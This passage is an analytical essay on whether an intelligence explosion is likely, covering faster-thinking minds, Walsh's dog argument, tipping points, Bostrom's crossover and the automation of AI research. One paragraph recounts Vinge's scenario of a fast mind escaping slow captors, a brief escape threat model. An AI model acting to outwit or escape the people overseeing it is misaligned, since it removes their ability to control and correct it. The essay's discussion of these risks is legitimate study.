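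Results from inside the AI companies suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares these results with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this discrepancy may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured the longer horizons directly. But the direction of the discrepancy is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

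Designing evaluations and choosing what to study are also parts of AI research, so the skills that the loop needs may not be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that if AI can speed up only some of the work, progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, unless AI also learns to improve the rest. They call this a growth spurt. For example, if training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI is good at improving only the second, then even cutting the second to 1 unit reduces the total only from 100 to 51, which is slightly less than a doubling of overall efficiency.

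## Does thinking faster make a mind more intelligent?

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor completes billions of cycles. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, digital components are ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. Walsh notes that people who expect a singularity often add that Moore's law keeps widening this advantage. They conclude that machines will overtake people by thinking faster.

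A mind may not run as fast as its components, because a program that imitates a brain might need thousands of operations to reproduce one event in one neuron. But even a small part of the components' speed advantage would be enormous. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

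### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh replies that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. In his book *2062*, excerpted in Scroll.in, he argues more fully that a dog has no complex language, so it could not hold a conversation or compose a sonnet at any speed. It would think about squirrels faster, but probably not much more deeply. He adds that human intelligence takes years of experience, during which people train their intuitions and learn to apply old ideas to new situations.

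He adapted the dog example from Vinge, who did expect a singularity. Vinge used it in a 1993 essay to distinguish "weak superhumanity," a mind like a person's that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity," something more that he found hard to describe. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight, and complained that many speculations about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

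Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape within a few such years. An ordinary human idea would be enough, because the prisoner would have time to find one that the captors had overlooked.

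The dog example shows that speed cannot supply an ability that a mind lacks completely, but it is much weaker evidence about a mind that already has the ability. The intelligence explosion argument starts from a machine that can do AI research as well as people can. If that machine runs ten times as fast, it can do more research in a year, even if none of it is deeper than a person's.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) objects that nobody has tested whether a faster-thinking dog could play chess. Animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, and he thinks it entirely possible that a dog with thousands of years of training would play decent chess. He also points out that IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher, and that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if sped up.

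The last two examples are about deadlines. With enough memory and the right program, the old processor would produce the same transcript, but too late for a live conversation. The ability comes from the program, and speed makes it useful in that setting. The dog experiment might surprise Walsh, but Yampolskiy gives little reason to expect it to. In earlier work, Yampolskiy had also accepted much of Walsh's point, writing that faster hardware improves a system's performance without making it better at improving itself.

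Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) suggest in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a machine could surpass people through more powerful mental representations. That is possible, but in suggesting it they concede that speed is not enough. They also say that brain emulation undermines the dog argument. This is a better reply, because an emulated researcher has a researcher's abilities from the start, and speeding it up produces a fast researcher. But the reply only works if someone can build the emulation.

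A standard formula for repeated attempts makes the difference between a weak ability and an absent one precise. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, use it to model how language models improve when they can try a problem many times. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

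1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is zero, the chance of success is zero however large k is, as in Walsh's example of the dog at the chessboard. When p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success. When p is one in a million, a thousand attempts give only a 0.1% chance, but a million attempts again give 63%. A slow mind with a tiny chance of success therefore looks the same as a mind with none until it is sped up enormously. The formula counts a success if any attempt is right, but in practice someone must also be able to tell which one it is.

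With unlimited speed, blind search could replace intelligence wherever a computer can check the answers. A program that tried every possible text would eventually write out every proof that exists. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes an idealized agent, AIXI, that would make optimal decisions in any situation if it had infinite computing power. But finite speed-ups hardly help a blind search. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, every extra character multiplies the number of possible texts by 50, so a millionfold speed-up adds fewer than four characters to the length of text the program can search in the same time. A mathematician finds proofs thousands of characters long by ignoring nearly all the possibilities, and extra speed does little to help a program that doesn't know which ones to ignore.

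### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence, like Vinge's weak superhumanity, does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

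Making a mind faster has different effects from adding more minds. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately find it only slightly sooner than one. A group can match a fast individual only if the task divides into parts that people can do at the same time, and even then the members have to spend time communicating. Hutter also sees no clear sign that decisions get more intelligent as more individuals take part in them, although an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant.

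Bostrom accepts that each form is better at some tasks, but argues that any of them could eventually build the others. This is the strongest answer a believer in the explosion can give to Walsh. A society of fast human-level researchers could use its extra centuries to design a mind of higher quality. The answer assumes that human-level researchers can take that step given enough time. If so, speed makes it happen sooner, but otherwise the extra centuries may be no more useful than the dog's thousand years.

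### A faster mind or a faster world

Hutter imagines a society of software people whose computers keep getting faster. If the computers sped up the inhabitants and their virtual surroundings equally, the inhabitants would not notice, because their conversations, inventions and arguments would follow one another just as before. If they could see the outside world, the people in it would look slower "but not dumber". On this account, a society can speed up enormously without anyone in it becoming more intelligent.

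The result changes if only the mind or only its surroundings speed up. When only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter compares this to working with slow colleagues who suddenly start to reply quickly. When only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, and its decisions should improve. Hutter suspects that this improvement has a limit too, because there may be only so much that anyone can work out from a given amount of information.

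A faster mind can make better decisions if the outside world sets its deadlines and it uses the extra thinking time well. How much better depends on the problem. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy, so a faster player gains nothing. In chess, a perfect strategy exists but would take far too long to compute, so a program that can examine more moves before its clock runs out generally plays better. An opponent who saw only the moves could not tell whether the program had a faster processor or a better understanding of the game. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

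Chess and similar games also weaken Walsh's point about experience. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. The programs started with random moves and learned only by playing against themselves. On a nine-by-nine board, a program reached nearly perfect play in a little under three hours on a single graphics card. Speed could supply the experience because the game was entirely inside the computer and ran as fast as the player did. A program that had to learn from patients or crops would have to wait for the patients to respond to treatment or the crops to grow.

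### What thinking time is worth

Researchers can measure the value of thinking time by comparing it with training. Training compute is the computation used to build a model, and inference compute is the computation the finished model uses while answering. A language model can use more inference compute by making several attempts or by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that produces tokens (words or pieces of words) faster can do more reasoning in the same time.

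Jones made an early estimate of how much thinking time extra training can replace. He trained about 200 Hex programs of different sizes and saved copies at many stages of training. He then had selected copies examine between 1 and 512 positions for each move. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training. He explained the result by noting that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the program for all of them.

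The exchange had limits. When Jones gave one program more and more search, its rating followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Within the range he tried, more search could not bring a badly trained program up to the level of the best ones. The result also comes from small programs playing one simple game, so there is no particular reason to expect the figure of 15 to hold for language models.

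In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models to estimate how much extra inference compute helps. He found that 100 times more typically raises a model's score from about 20% to 80% on tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Each tenfold increase adds about 30 percentage points, so if an answer costs one dollar at 20%, it costs ten dollars at 50% and a hundred at 80%. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that made these models good at reasoning, would take about 10,000 times more training compute.

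Ord describes inference scaling as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. He worried that companies were losing the ability to turn extra computing power into intelligence at all, because further reinforcement learning would soon cost too much.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed that extra thinking was often the cheaper way to improve at tasks a model could already do, but it thought the 10,000 figure rested on little data, because Ord had read it off a few points on charts. Better training methods could also change the figure considerably. Epoch also noted that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. On those tasks, the earlier models were in the same position as the dog.

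Training also reduces how much thinking a given result requires. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, roughly an eighth of the written reasoning, so not all the progress of that year came from letting models think for longer.

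Roberts and colleagues looked for the best way to divide computing power between training and repeated attempts. A model with half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) needs about half as much computing power to run, so it can make twice as many attempts with the same amount. They compared 106 small language models on eight fairly simple tasks. Their best plan was to train a much smaller model than usual on much more text, then let it try many times. A weaker mind can therefore beat a stronger one if it gets more attempts. But the largest of these models had under a billion parameters, and the researchers chose tasks easy enough for them to solve.

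On many problems, the gains from longer thinking run out early. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes an experiment that stopped a reasoning model after different numbers of tokens. On two collections of routine mathematics problems, the model was essentially as accurate with 256 tokens as with no limit. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes this kind of pattern with a formula in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning towards a ceiling that depends on the model, so exceeding that ceiling requires a better model.

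Long reasoning can be a sign that a model is stuck. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to translate material from logic into a form that a computer can check. Its failed attempts typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its successful ones. Hard problems cause both long reasoning and failure, so this does not mean that the extra thinking did harm.

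*TuringSpace* (2026) avoids part of that difficulty by comparing ten models on the same interactive visual puzzles. The models that thought most tended to do worst, with a correlation of −0.75 between success and the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. The stronger models used more of their thinking on the hard puzzles, while the weaker ones thought almost as long about easy puzzles as about hard ones. Running a model on a faster processor does not give it the ability to judge which problems need more thought.

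### A proof on the third day

A strong model can now accomplish a great deal in a few days. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof using instances of an Anthropic model that is not public. The system completed the proof on the third day of the run and then improved it twice, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, confirmed it.

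The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits (zeros and ones) and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. If the output varies substantially as the bits change, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. How large that influence must be depends on the polynomial's degree (the largest number of bits it multiplies together), not on how many bits there are. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he and Andris Ambainis posed the problem in 2009 because they had shown that the conjecture, if true, would rule out a class of quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data. Most experts already doubted that such speed-ups existed, but nobody could prove they didn't, and an attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

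The theorem shows that machines can now reason for days and reach a result that specialists had sought for 17 years. The ratio of 17 years to three days, about 2,000, does not measure how much faster the system thinks than they do, because mathematicians did not work on the problem continuously and had proved special cases before the system began. It is also unclear how much speed contributed to the result. The system had several copies of a very capable model, so all three of Bostrom's forms may have contributed. One way to separate their effects would be to give an older model the same number of steps and see how far it got.

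Mathematics also suits a fast mind unusually well. A mathematician does not need to wait for cells to grow or for a factory to deliver a part, and a computer can check the finished proof.

### Thinking and waiting

In most research, thinking is only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends 30 days designing an experiment and interpreting its results, and the experiment itself takes another 30. If the researcher thought ten times as fast, the thinking would take three days, but the experiment would still take 30. The cycle would fall from 60 days to 33, making research about 1.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thought, the cycle would take 30 days.

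If waiting takes up a share w of the original time and thinking becomes s times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up with thinking 10 times as fast | Speed-up with infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No limit |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Proving a theorem belongs near the top of this table, and testing a drug that takes years to act belongs near the bottom. AI research lies in between. Its experiments run on computers, so faster hardware shortens them, but researchers share a limited supply of chips, which economists such as Cunningham and colleagues treat as a possible bottleneck. Because of this limit, the field as a whole may speed up by much less than staff at AI companies do when they report working several times faster with AI.

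The table is based on the researcher running the same experiments as before. But a researcher who thinks ten times as fast has ten months of thinking time during each month-long experiment, and could use it to plan better ones. Suppose a problem used to take eight experiments, or 16 months, and better planning reduces the number to five. The project now takes five and a half months, a speedup of 2.9 times, which exceeds the table's limit of 2. With more equipment, the researcher could also run several experiments at once, if none depends on another's results.

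Thought can sometimes replace an experiment. Vinge observed that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and he expected computers to do the same at much higher speeds. But a simulation can only work out the consequences of what its designers put into it, so a simulated drug trial won't reveal a side effect that depends on an unknown process in the liver.

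Waiting also changes Yudkowsky's series, in which infinitely many doublings of computing speed fit into four years. The series holds only if all the work speeds up with the designers. If 21 of the first 24 months are design work and the other three are factory time that nobody can shorten, the doublings take 24 months, 13.5, 8.25, 5.6 and so on, approaching three months. Computing speed would still end up growing almost sixteenfold a year, but it would never reach a singularity.

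## Is human-level intelligence a tipping point?

People who expect an intelligence explosion often suppose that the tipping point, the level above which self-improvement sustains itself, is at or near the human level. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems were "inching ever-closer to a critical threshold". In a later magazine version of his paper, Walsh defines the singularity as the hypothesis that self-improving machines will be a tipping point. He objects that nobody has given a good reason for putting the tipping point at the human level.

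### Critical mass

The idea is older than Good's argument. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared minds with atomic piles, the early name for nuclear reactors. A neutron that enters a pile can split an atom, which releases more neutrons that can split more atoms. This chain reaction dies away in a small pile because too many neutrons escape, but in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile.

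In Turing's analogy, an idea that enters a mind from outside plays the role of the neutron. If each idea leads on average to k more, one idea produces 1 + k + k² + k³ + … ideas in all, counting itself. When k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 ideas for a k of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small increase in k, from 0.99 to 1.01, is therefore enough to let a single idea set off an endless stream.

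Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size, that a "smallish proportion" were above it, and that animals were very definitely below. He then asked whether anyone could make a machine that was above it. He did not present this as evidence, and called such comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief". His threshold runs through the human range, so a machine that matched the average person would still be below it. The minds he placed above the threshold also produce theories rather than better minds, and a person could keep producing theories without getting better at it.

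In lectures in the late 1940s, John von Neumann concluded that a machine needs a minimum number of parts before it can build machines as complicated as itself or more so. He had observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, while living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and evolution has produced more complicated ones over time. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts.

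*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains the design von Neumann used to show that a machine can reproduce itself. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a coded blueprint describes, a copier, which duplicates the blueprint, and a controller, which runs the other two in the right order. The blueprint describes all three parts. The copier duplicates it, the constructor follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to the result. Because the copier duplicates the blueprint's symbols without interpreting them, the blueprint does not have to contain a description of itself. If someone adds a fourth part, an accidental change to its description will pass to all later generations, and evolution can begin.

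Bacteria are above von Neumann's threshold for reproduction, although they have almost no intelligence. Where a threshold lies therefore depends on the process, and the threshold for self-improvement can't be inferred from the one for reproduction. Evolution also took more than three billion years to get from single cells to people. A process can sustain itself and still be extremely slow, so finding a tipping point would not by itself show that an intelligence explosion would be fast.

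### Walsh's argument

Walsh calls his objection the "anthropocentric" argument. It has four steps:

1. Intelligence is a wide spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people.
2. The human part of the spectrum is a range, and descriptions of the singularity leave unclear whether machines have to pass the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived.
3. Science has repeatedly found people to be less special than they thought. Copernicus taught that the universe does not revolve around the earth, Darwin that people differ little from apes, and AI will probably teach that human intelligence is nothing special either.
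4. There is therefore no reason to suppose that the human level is a tipping point.

Walsh concludes that evidence for a tipping point at the human level is missing. He doesn't claim there is evidence against one, and he says that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, much as Thorstad does.

The spectrum in step 1 could have a threshold anywhere along it. A nuclear pile, for example, goes critical when someone adds one more brick of the same kind as the ones before. But step 1 does remove one possible reason to expect a threshold at the human level, which is that human minds differ in kind from all others.

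Step 2 is a fair complaint about loosely stated predictions. In the *Scroll.in* excerpt from his book, Walsh adds the smartest person in the room, the smartest on the planet today and the smartest who might ever live to the list of candidates. Chalmers had given separate names to the average and the best, but defining the levels doesn't establish which, if any, is enough to start the loop.

The right comparison may be with the whole research community rather than an individual. Thousands of people do AI research and build on one another's results, and the best of them could not have produced a modern language model alone. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the next part of Bostrom's book, describes a curve on which a machine passes the human level and later equals human civilization as a whole. If only the research community as a whole is above the critical size, a single machine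 as good as its best member could be below it. But a company with one such machine could run many copies of it.

Step 3 is the weakest. Copernicus's discovery concerned where people live and Darwin's concerned their ancestry, and neither shows what human minds can bring about. Darwin's discovery even fits the opposite view. If people differ only a little from apes, and only people build computers, then a small difference in minds has had a very large effect, as one would expect near a threshold. "People are not special" is therefore not a safe premise, though whether brains and human history show such a threshold needs separate evidence.

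Without step 3, step 4 still has some force, because it would be a coincidence if the tipping point were exactly at the human level. Suppose there are a hundred levels of intelligence, people are at level 50, and the tipping point is equally likely to be at any level. The chance that it is at level 50 is then 1%. But an explosion only requires the tipping point to be no higher than the level of the best machine people can build. If that machine is at level 60, the chance is 60%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the claim Walsh attacks can be much less probable than the one the explosion argument needs.

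### Are people intelligent enough to start it?

Walsh considers the argument that people are special because only they are intelligent enough to design new intelligence, which will not have to wait for reproduction and evolution. He replies that this "supposes its conclusion" by assuming that people can design a sufficiently intelligent machine and that such a machine could start a runaway process. Either assumption could be false. People might build a superhuman machine that was still not good enough to set off an explosion.

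He is right as a point of logic, but people's ability to build machines that help to build machines has become observable since 2016. According to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), AI wrote a single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in January 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. These figures make the first assumption more plausible than it was in 2016, though code is only part of the work. They don't show whether the process could keep itself going.

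A commenter called antigonus explained why a better designer might not be enough for an intelligence explosion, in the discussion below lukeprog (2011), *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*. Let T(x, y) be the time a designer of intelligence x needs to create a mind of intelligence y. For any fixed y, we would expect more intelligent designers to need less time. But each generation has to design a mind more intelligent than itself, so the time that matters is T(x, x + 1), in which the target rises along with the designer. According to antigonus, people confuse the time for a fixed target with the time for a rising one "shockingly often".

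For example, suppose people are at intelligence level 100 and need 10 years to design a machine at level 101. They would need 60 years to design one at level 102, while the new machine could do it in 20. The machine is three times as good a designer as people, yet it takes twice as long to advance one level as they did. If this pattern continued, each generation would be a better designer than the last, but progress would keep slowing.

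In his book, Walsh goes further and argues that any tipping point is probably at or above the human level. If it were lower, people could likely simulate a machine at that level today and use it to build a more intelligent one, which would start the process. He adds that the tipping point could be well above the human level, and people might not be intelligent enough to reach it. In the example with a hundred levels, if the tipping point must be at level 50 or higher and people can build machines up to level 60, the chance that it is within reach falls from 60% to about 22%.

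The argument assumes that people can build any mind less intelligent than their own, but neuroscientists cannot build a working simulation of a mouse's mind. It also assumes that machines can be ranked above or below people on a single scale, and Walsh denies that human intelligence can be measured on one. A machine could be worse than people at most things but better at those that AI research requires. Yampolskiy likewise does not rule out a system below the human level as a starting point, though he thinks the human level is more likely.

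A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If existing machines were above the tipping point, and someone had set them to work on improving themselves, the loop would already be sustaining itself. So the tipping point is probably above the level of any machine tried this way so far. Even this version assumes that people would notice the loop, which they might not if it began slowly. Because this lower bound depends on the machines people have built, it rises each year as the machines improve.

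Walsh, who worries that people might be unable to reach a high tipping point, also overlooks how much AI systems below that point could help them. In Turing's comparison, a mind with k = 0.9 turns each idea it receives into ten. If AI systems amplified human research in this way, progress would stop soon after people stopped contributing, but while people kept working, they would get ten times as far for the same effort. People and subcritical machines together could therefore reach a level that people alone could not.

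Walsh has nonetheless warned for years about AI's risks to society, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh* (2026).

### Universal machines and universal explainers

Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that human intelligence is special, and he bases this on the Church-Turing thesis rather than on vanity. The thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an endless memory tape, can calculate anything a person could calculate by following rules with unlimited time and paper. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given the right program. Yampolskiy argues that the thesis makes human-level intelligence equivalent to a universal machine, which he calls "a very special machine in terms of its capabilities".

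Universality is a threshold, since a small design change may take a machine from running only some programs to running all of them. But computers crossed it in the 1940s, and an ordinary phone is as universal as a person in this sense. None of these machines began to improve itself. The thesis also ignores how long a calculation takes, which matters to the explosion argument. Universality may well be necessary for an explosion, but it cannot be what distinguishes the human level from a phone's.

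The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He is responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers, pencils and paper can make up the difference. Any other kind of obstacle would mean that part of the world has no explanation people could grasp, and he thinks believing in such a realm is like believing in the supernatural.

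Deutsch guesses that every true AI will also be a universal explainer, and that it will arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. This would answer Walsh directly, because the spectrum from cockroach to mouse to human would then have a break just before humans.

Deutsch's view, if correct, would also rule out much of what Good predicted. If people can already understand everything that can be understood, no machine can surpass people in the way that people surpass mice. A machine can only be faster, have more memory or exist in more copies. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and collective superintelligence would remain possible, but quality superintelligence would not. Deutsch's view therefore supports a threshold at the human level but denies that there is a higher kind of mind beyond it.

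One commenter in the discussion objected that human memory is finite and that people cannot wipe and reprogram their brains, so the wiring they were born with may limit what they can think. Another replied that people can always make more memory when they need it. A third answered that a person can work through a huge calculation with pencil and paper without understanding the result. Such a limit would also be hard to demonstrate, because no human could give an example of something no human can think of.

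On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Deutsch about differences between people. In a survey of American adults, between 21% and 24% were at the lowest level of literacy and could not reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. If everyone is a universal explainer, everyone should be able to explain quantum computing. A defender could say that people who can't explain it lack the knowledge and interest rather than the capacity, but this makes the claim very hard to test. It also makes the claim less useful for predicting an intelligence explosion, since a machine could be a universal explainer and have no more to contribute to AI research than most people.

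Recent progress doesn't look much like a jump either. Deutsch argued that getting better at imitating people would not bring a program closer to thinking. Language models began by imitating human text, improved steadily for years, and can now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. He could still say that a proof is not an explanation, or that the jump has yet to come.

### A threshold of self-knowledge

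Zhang and colleagues propose a different kind of threshold. They suggest that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can introspect, meaning that it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They call this the introspection threshold and present it as the AI counterpart of von Neumann's minimum size for self-reproducing machines.

The mathematics begins with a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine stores a template of itself as data and has an instruction that inserts the template into itself, so it has much the same two-part structure as von Neumann's machine and its blueprint. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes the trick. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

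φₑ ≃ φ_f(e),

where φₑ is what program e computes and ≃ means that two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs. Let f be the procedure that takes a program and returns one that simulates it for a fixed number of steps. The theorem then guarantees that some program simulates itself. Zhang and colleagues add a part that scores the simulation and another that modifies the code in response. When this program runs, it produces an edited version of itself, and that version can do the same.

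The theorem proves that such programs exist, but not that an AI system needs to be one, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a conjecture. They also do not say that crossing it would guarantee progress. The edited program is better only if the scoring is good, and they show that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings.

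Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't imply that the tipping point is at the human level. A quine can be one line long, so a program can contain a complete description of itself without being intelligent. People are intelligent but have no such description, which leads Yampolskiy to doubt that human-level intelligence is enough. People have access to their source code, in the form of DNA, but do not understand how it gives rise to their intelligence. A machine might have to be well above the human level to understand itself, and he sees no obvious way to tell how far above.

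But an AI system may not need to understand itself to build a better one. Engineers have greatly improved language models without being able to simulate one in their heads or explain most of what happens inside it. They change the training method, run an experiment and keep what works. An AI system with access to a successor's code and test results could improve it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues are right that a single program improving itself in isolation needs access to its own code, but that point doesn't cover a laboratory full of AI researchers.

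Everitt and colleagues answer Walsh with an idea from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Evolution produced both the bodies and the behaviour of bacteria. It also produced human brains, but people can redesign what is in them by learning. An artificial general intelligence could redesign both its software and its hardware, which might allow much faster development. This is a good reason to expect machines to be easier to improve than people, but it applies to machines at any level of intelligence, since people design every part of a pocket calculator too. The human level could still matter because a machine might need to be about that intelligent before it could redesign itself.

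### The level of the people who do the work

The best reply to Walsh is that human intelligence has no special place in nature, but the human level still matters because humans currently do AI research. Once machines can do that research as well as people can, companies can use them instead and are no longer limited by the number of researchers they can hire. If chimpanzees did the research, the chimpanzee level would matter instead. Copernicus and Darwin have no more bearing on this than on how good a machine must be to replace a translator.

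This substitution reply underlies most current warnings. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic warned in a paper that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. According to 정, the paper had 22 authors, who expected that within two years AI would be able to do most of the complex research projects that now take people months. They used "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into months. By that definition, an explosion could happen without a tipping point, because a large speed-up is enough even if it never feeds on itself.

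The reply also gives a better answer to Walsh's question about which humans machines have to match. They have to match whoever does the job, at that job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says so explicitly in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He predicts that AI systems will be as good as the best people at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects this to compress so much progress into a single year that by 2030 AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field.

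Patel does not think current models are at the human level in general. When a reader objected that AI was not transforming his own job, Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He called it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. He is concerned with expert ability in one field, which machines might reach before they can do many ordinary jobs.

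So there is good reason to watch for AI that reaches the level of human AI researchers, and Walsh's argument doesn't count against doing so. But replacing the researchers would not necessarily mean passing a tipping point. A company that replaced every translator with software would translate much more, but its translations would not improve the software unless somebody used them for that. AI research does feed back into the machines that do it, but the substitution reply doesn't establish how strong that feedback is.

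### Crossover

Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system improves mainly through its own work rather than the work of others. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve).

Before the crossover, improving the system adds little to the total effort. Suppose outside researchers contribute 100 units of effort and the system contributes 10. If the system becomes twice as productive, the total rises from 110 to 120, or about 9%. At the crossover, the system also contributes 100, and doubling its productivity raises the total from 200 to 300, or 50%. When it contributes 900, doubling raises the total from 1,000 to 1,900, or 90%. The feedback gets stronger as the system's share grows, without a jump when the share passes one half.

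*Superintelligence 6* illustrates the early stage with Google, whose employees use its search engine. If they spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, making the engine 10% faster would save them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Google would come close to crossover only if its products did nearly everything for its employees, so that a 10% improvement in the products made the employees almost 10% more productive.

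Crossover differs from a tipping point. After crossover, most of the optimization power comes from the system itself, but growth still slows if recalcitrance rises faster than optimization power. Crossover also doesn't have to happen at the human level. A system less capable than the best researchers could reach it by doing a great deal of routine work, and a more capable system could fall short of it if thousands of people and older programs were still contributing more.

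Bostrom expects the crossover to follow fairly soon after the human level, and he thinks it likely that the whole rise to superintelligence will take at most a few years. In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He considers a slow takeoff the least likely but does not exclude it. He expects a faster one partly because a human-level machine will attract interest and money, and because it can quickly absorb what people have already produced, for example by reading the whole internet.

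Several members of the reading group found this unconvincing. One asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching the human level. Later events support that objection, since developers trained language models on a large part of the internet's text long before the models could do research. The same applies to cheap hardware, because if more of it helps, developers will probably have bought it before AI reaches the human level, leaving no easy gains to make at that point.

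In its discussion notes, the group also questions whether a single project could come to produce more useful inputs for itself than the rest of the world does, since interest in a technology often grows without this happening. This is a stronger objection to one machine overtaking the rest of the world than to an explosion in the whole AI industry. If many companies share the same kinds of AI researcher, the industry can reach crossover without any one company doing so.

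### What happens as machines take over the tasks

Machines are unlikely to replace researchers all at once. They take over some tasks, then others, and the tasks left to people hold research back just as waiting for experiments does. Suppose that a research project consists of 100 tasks that each take a day and have to be done one after another. If a share f of them becomes instantaneous, research becomes

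1/(1 − f)

times as fast.

| Share of tasks automated | Days of human work left | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit | 100 |

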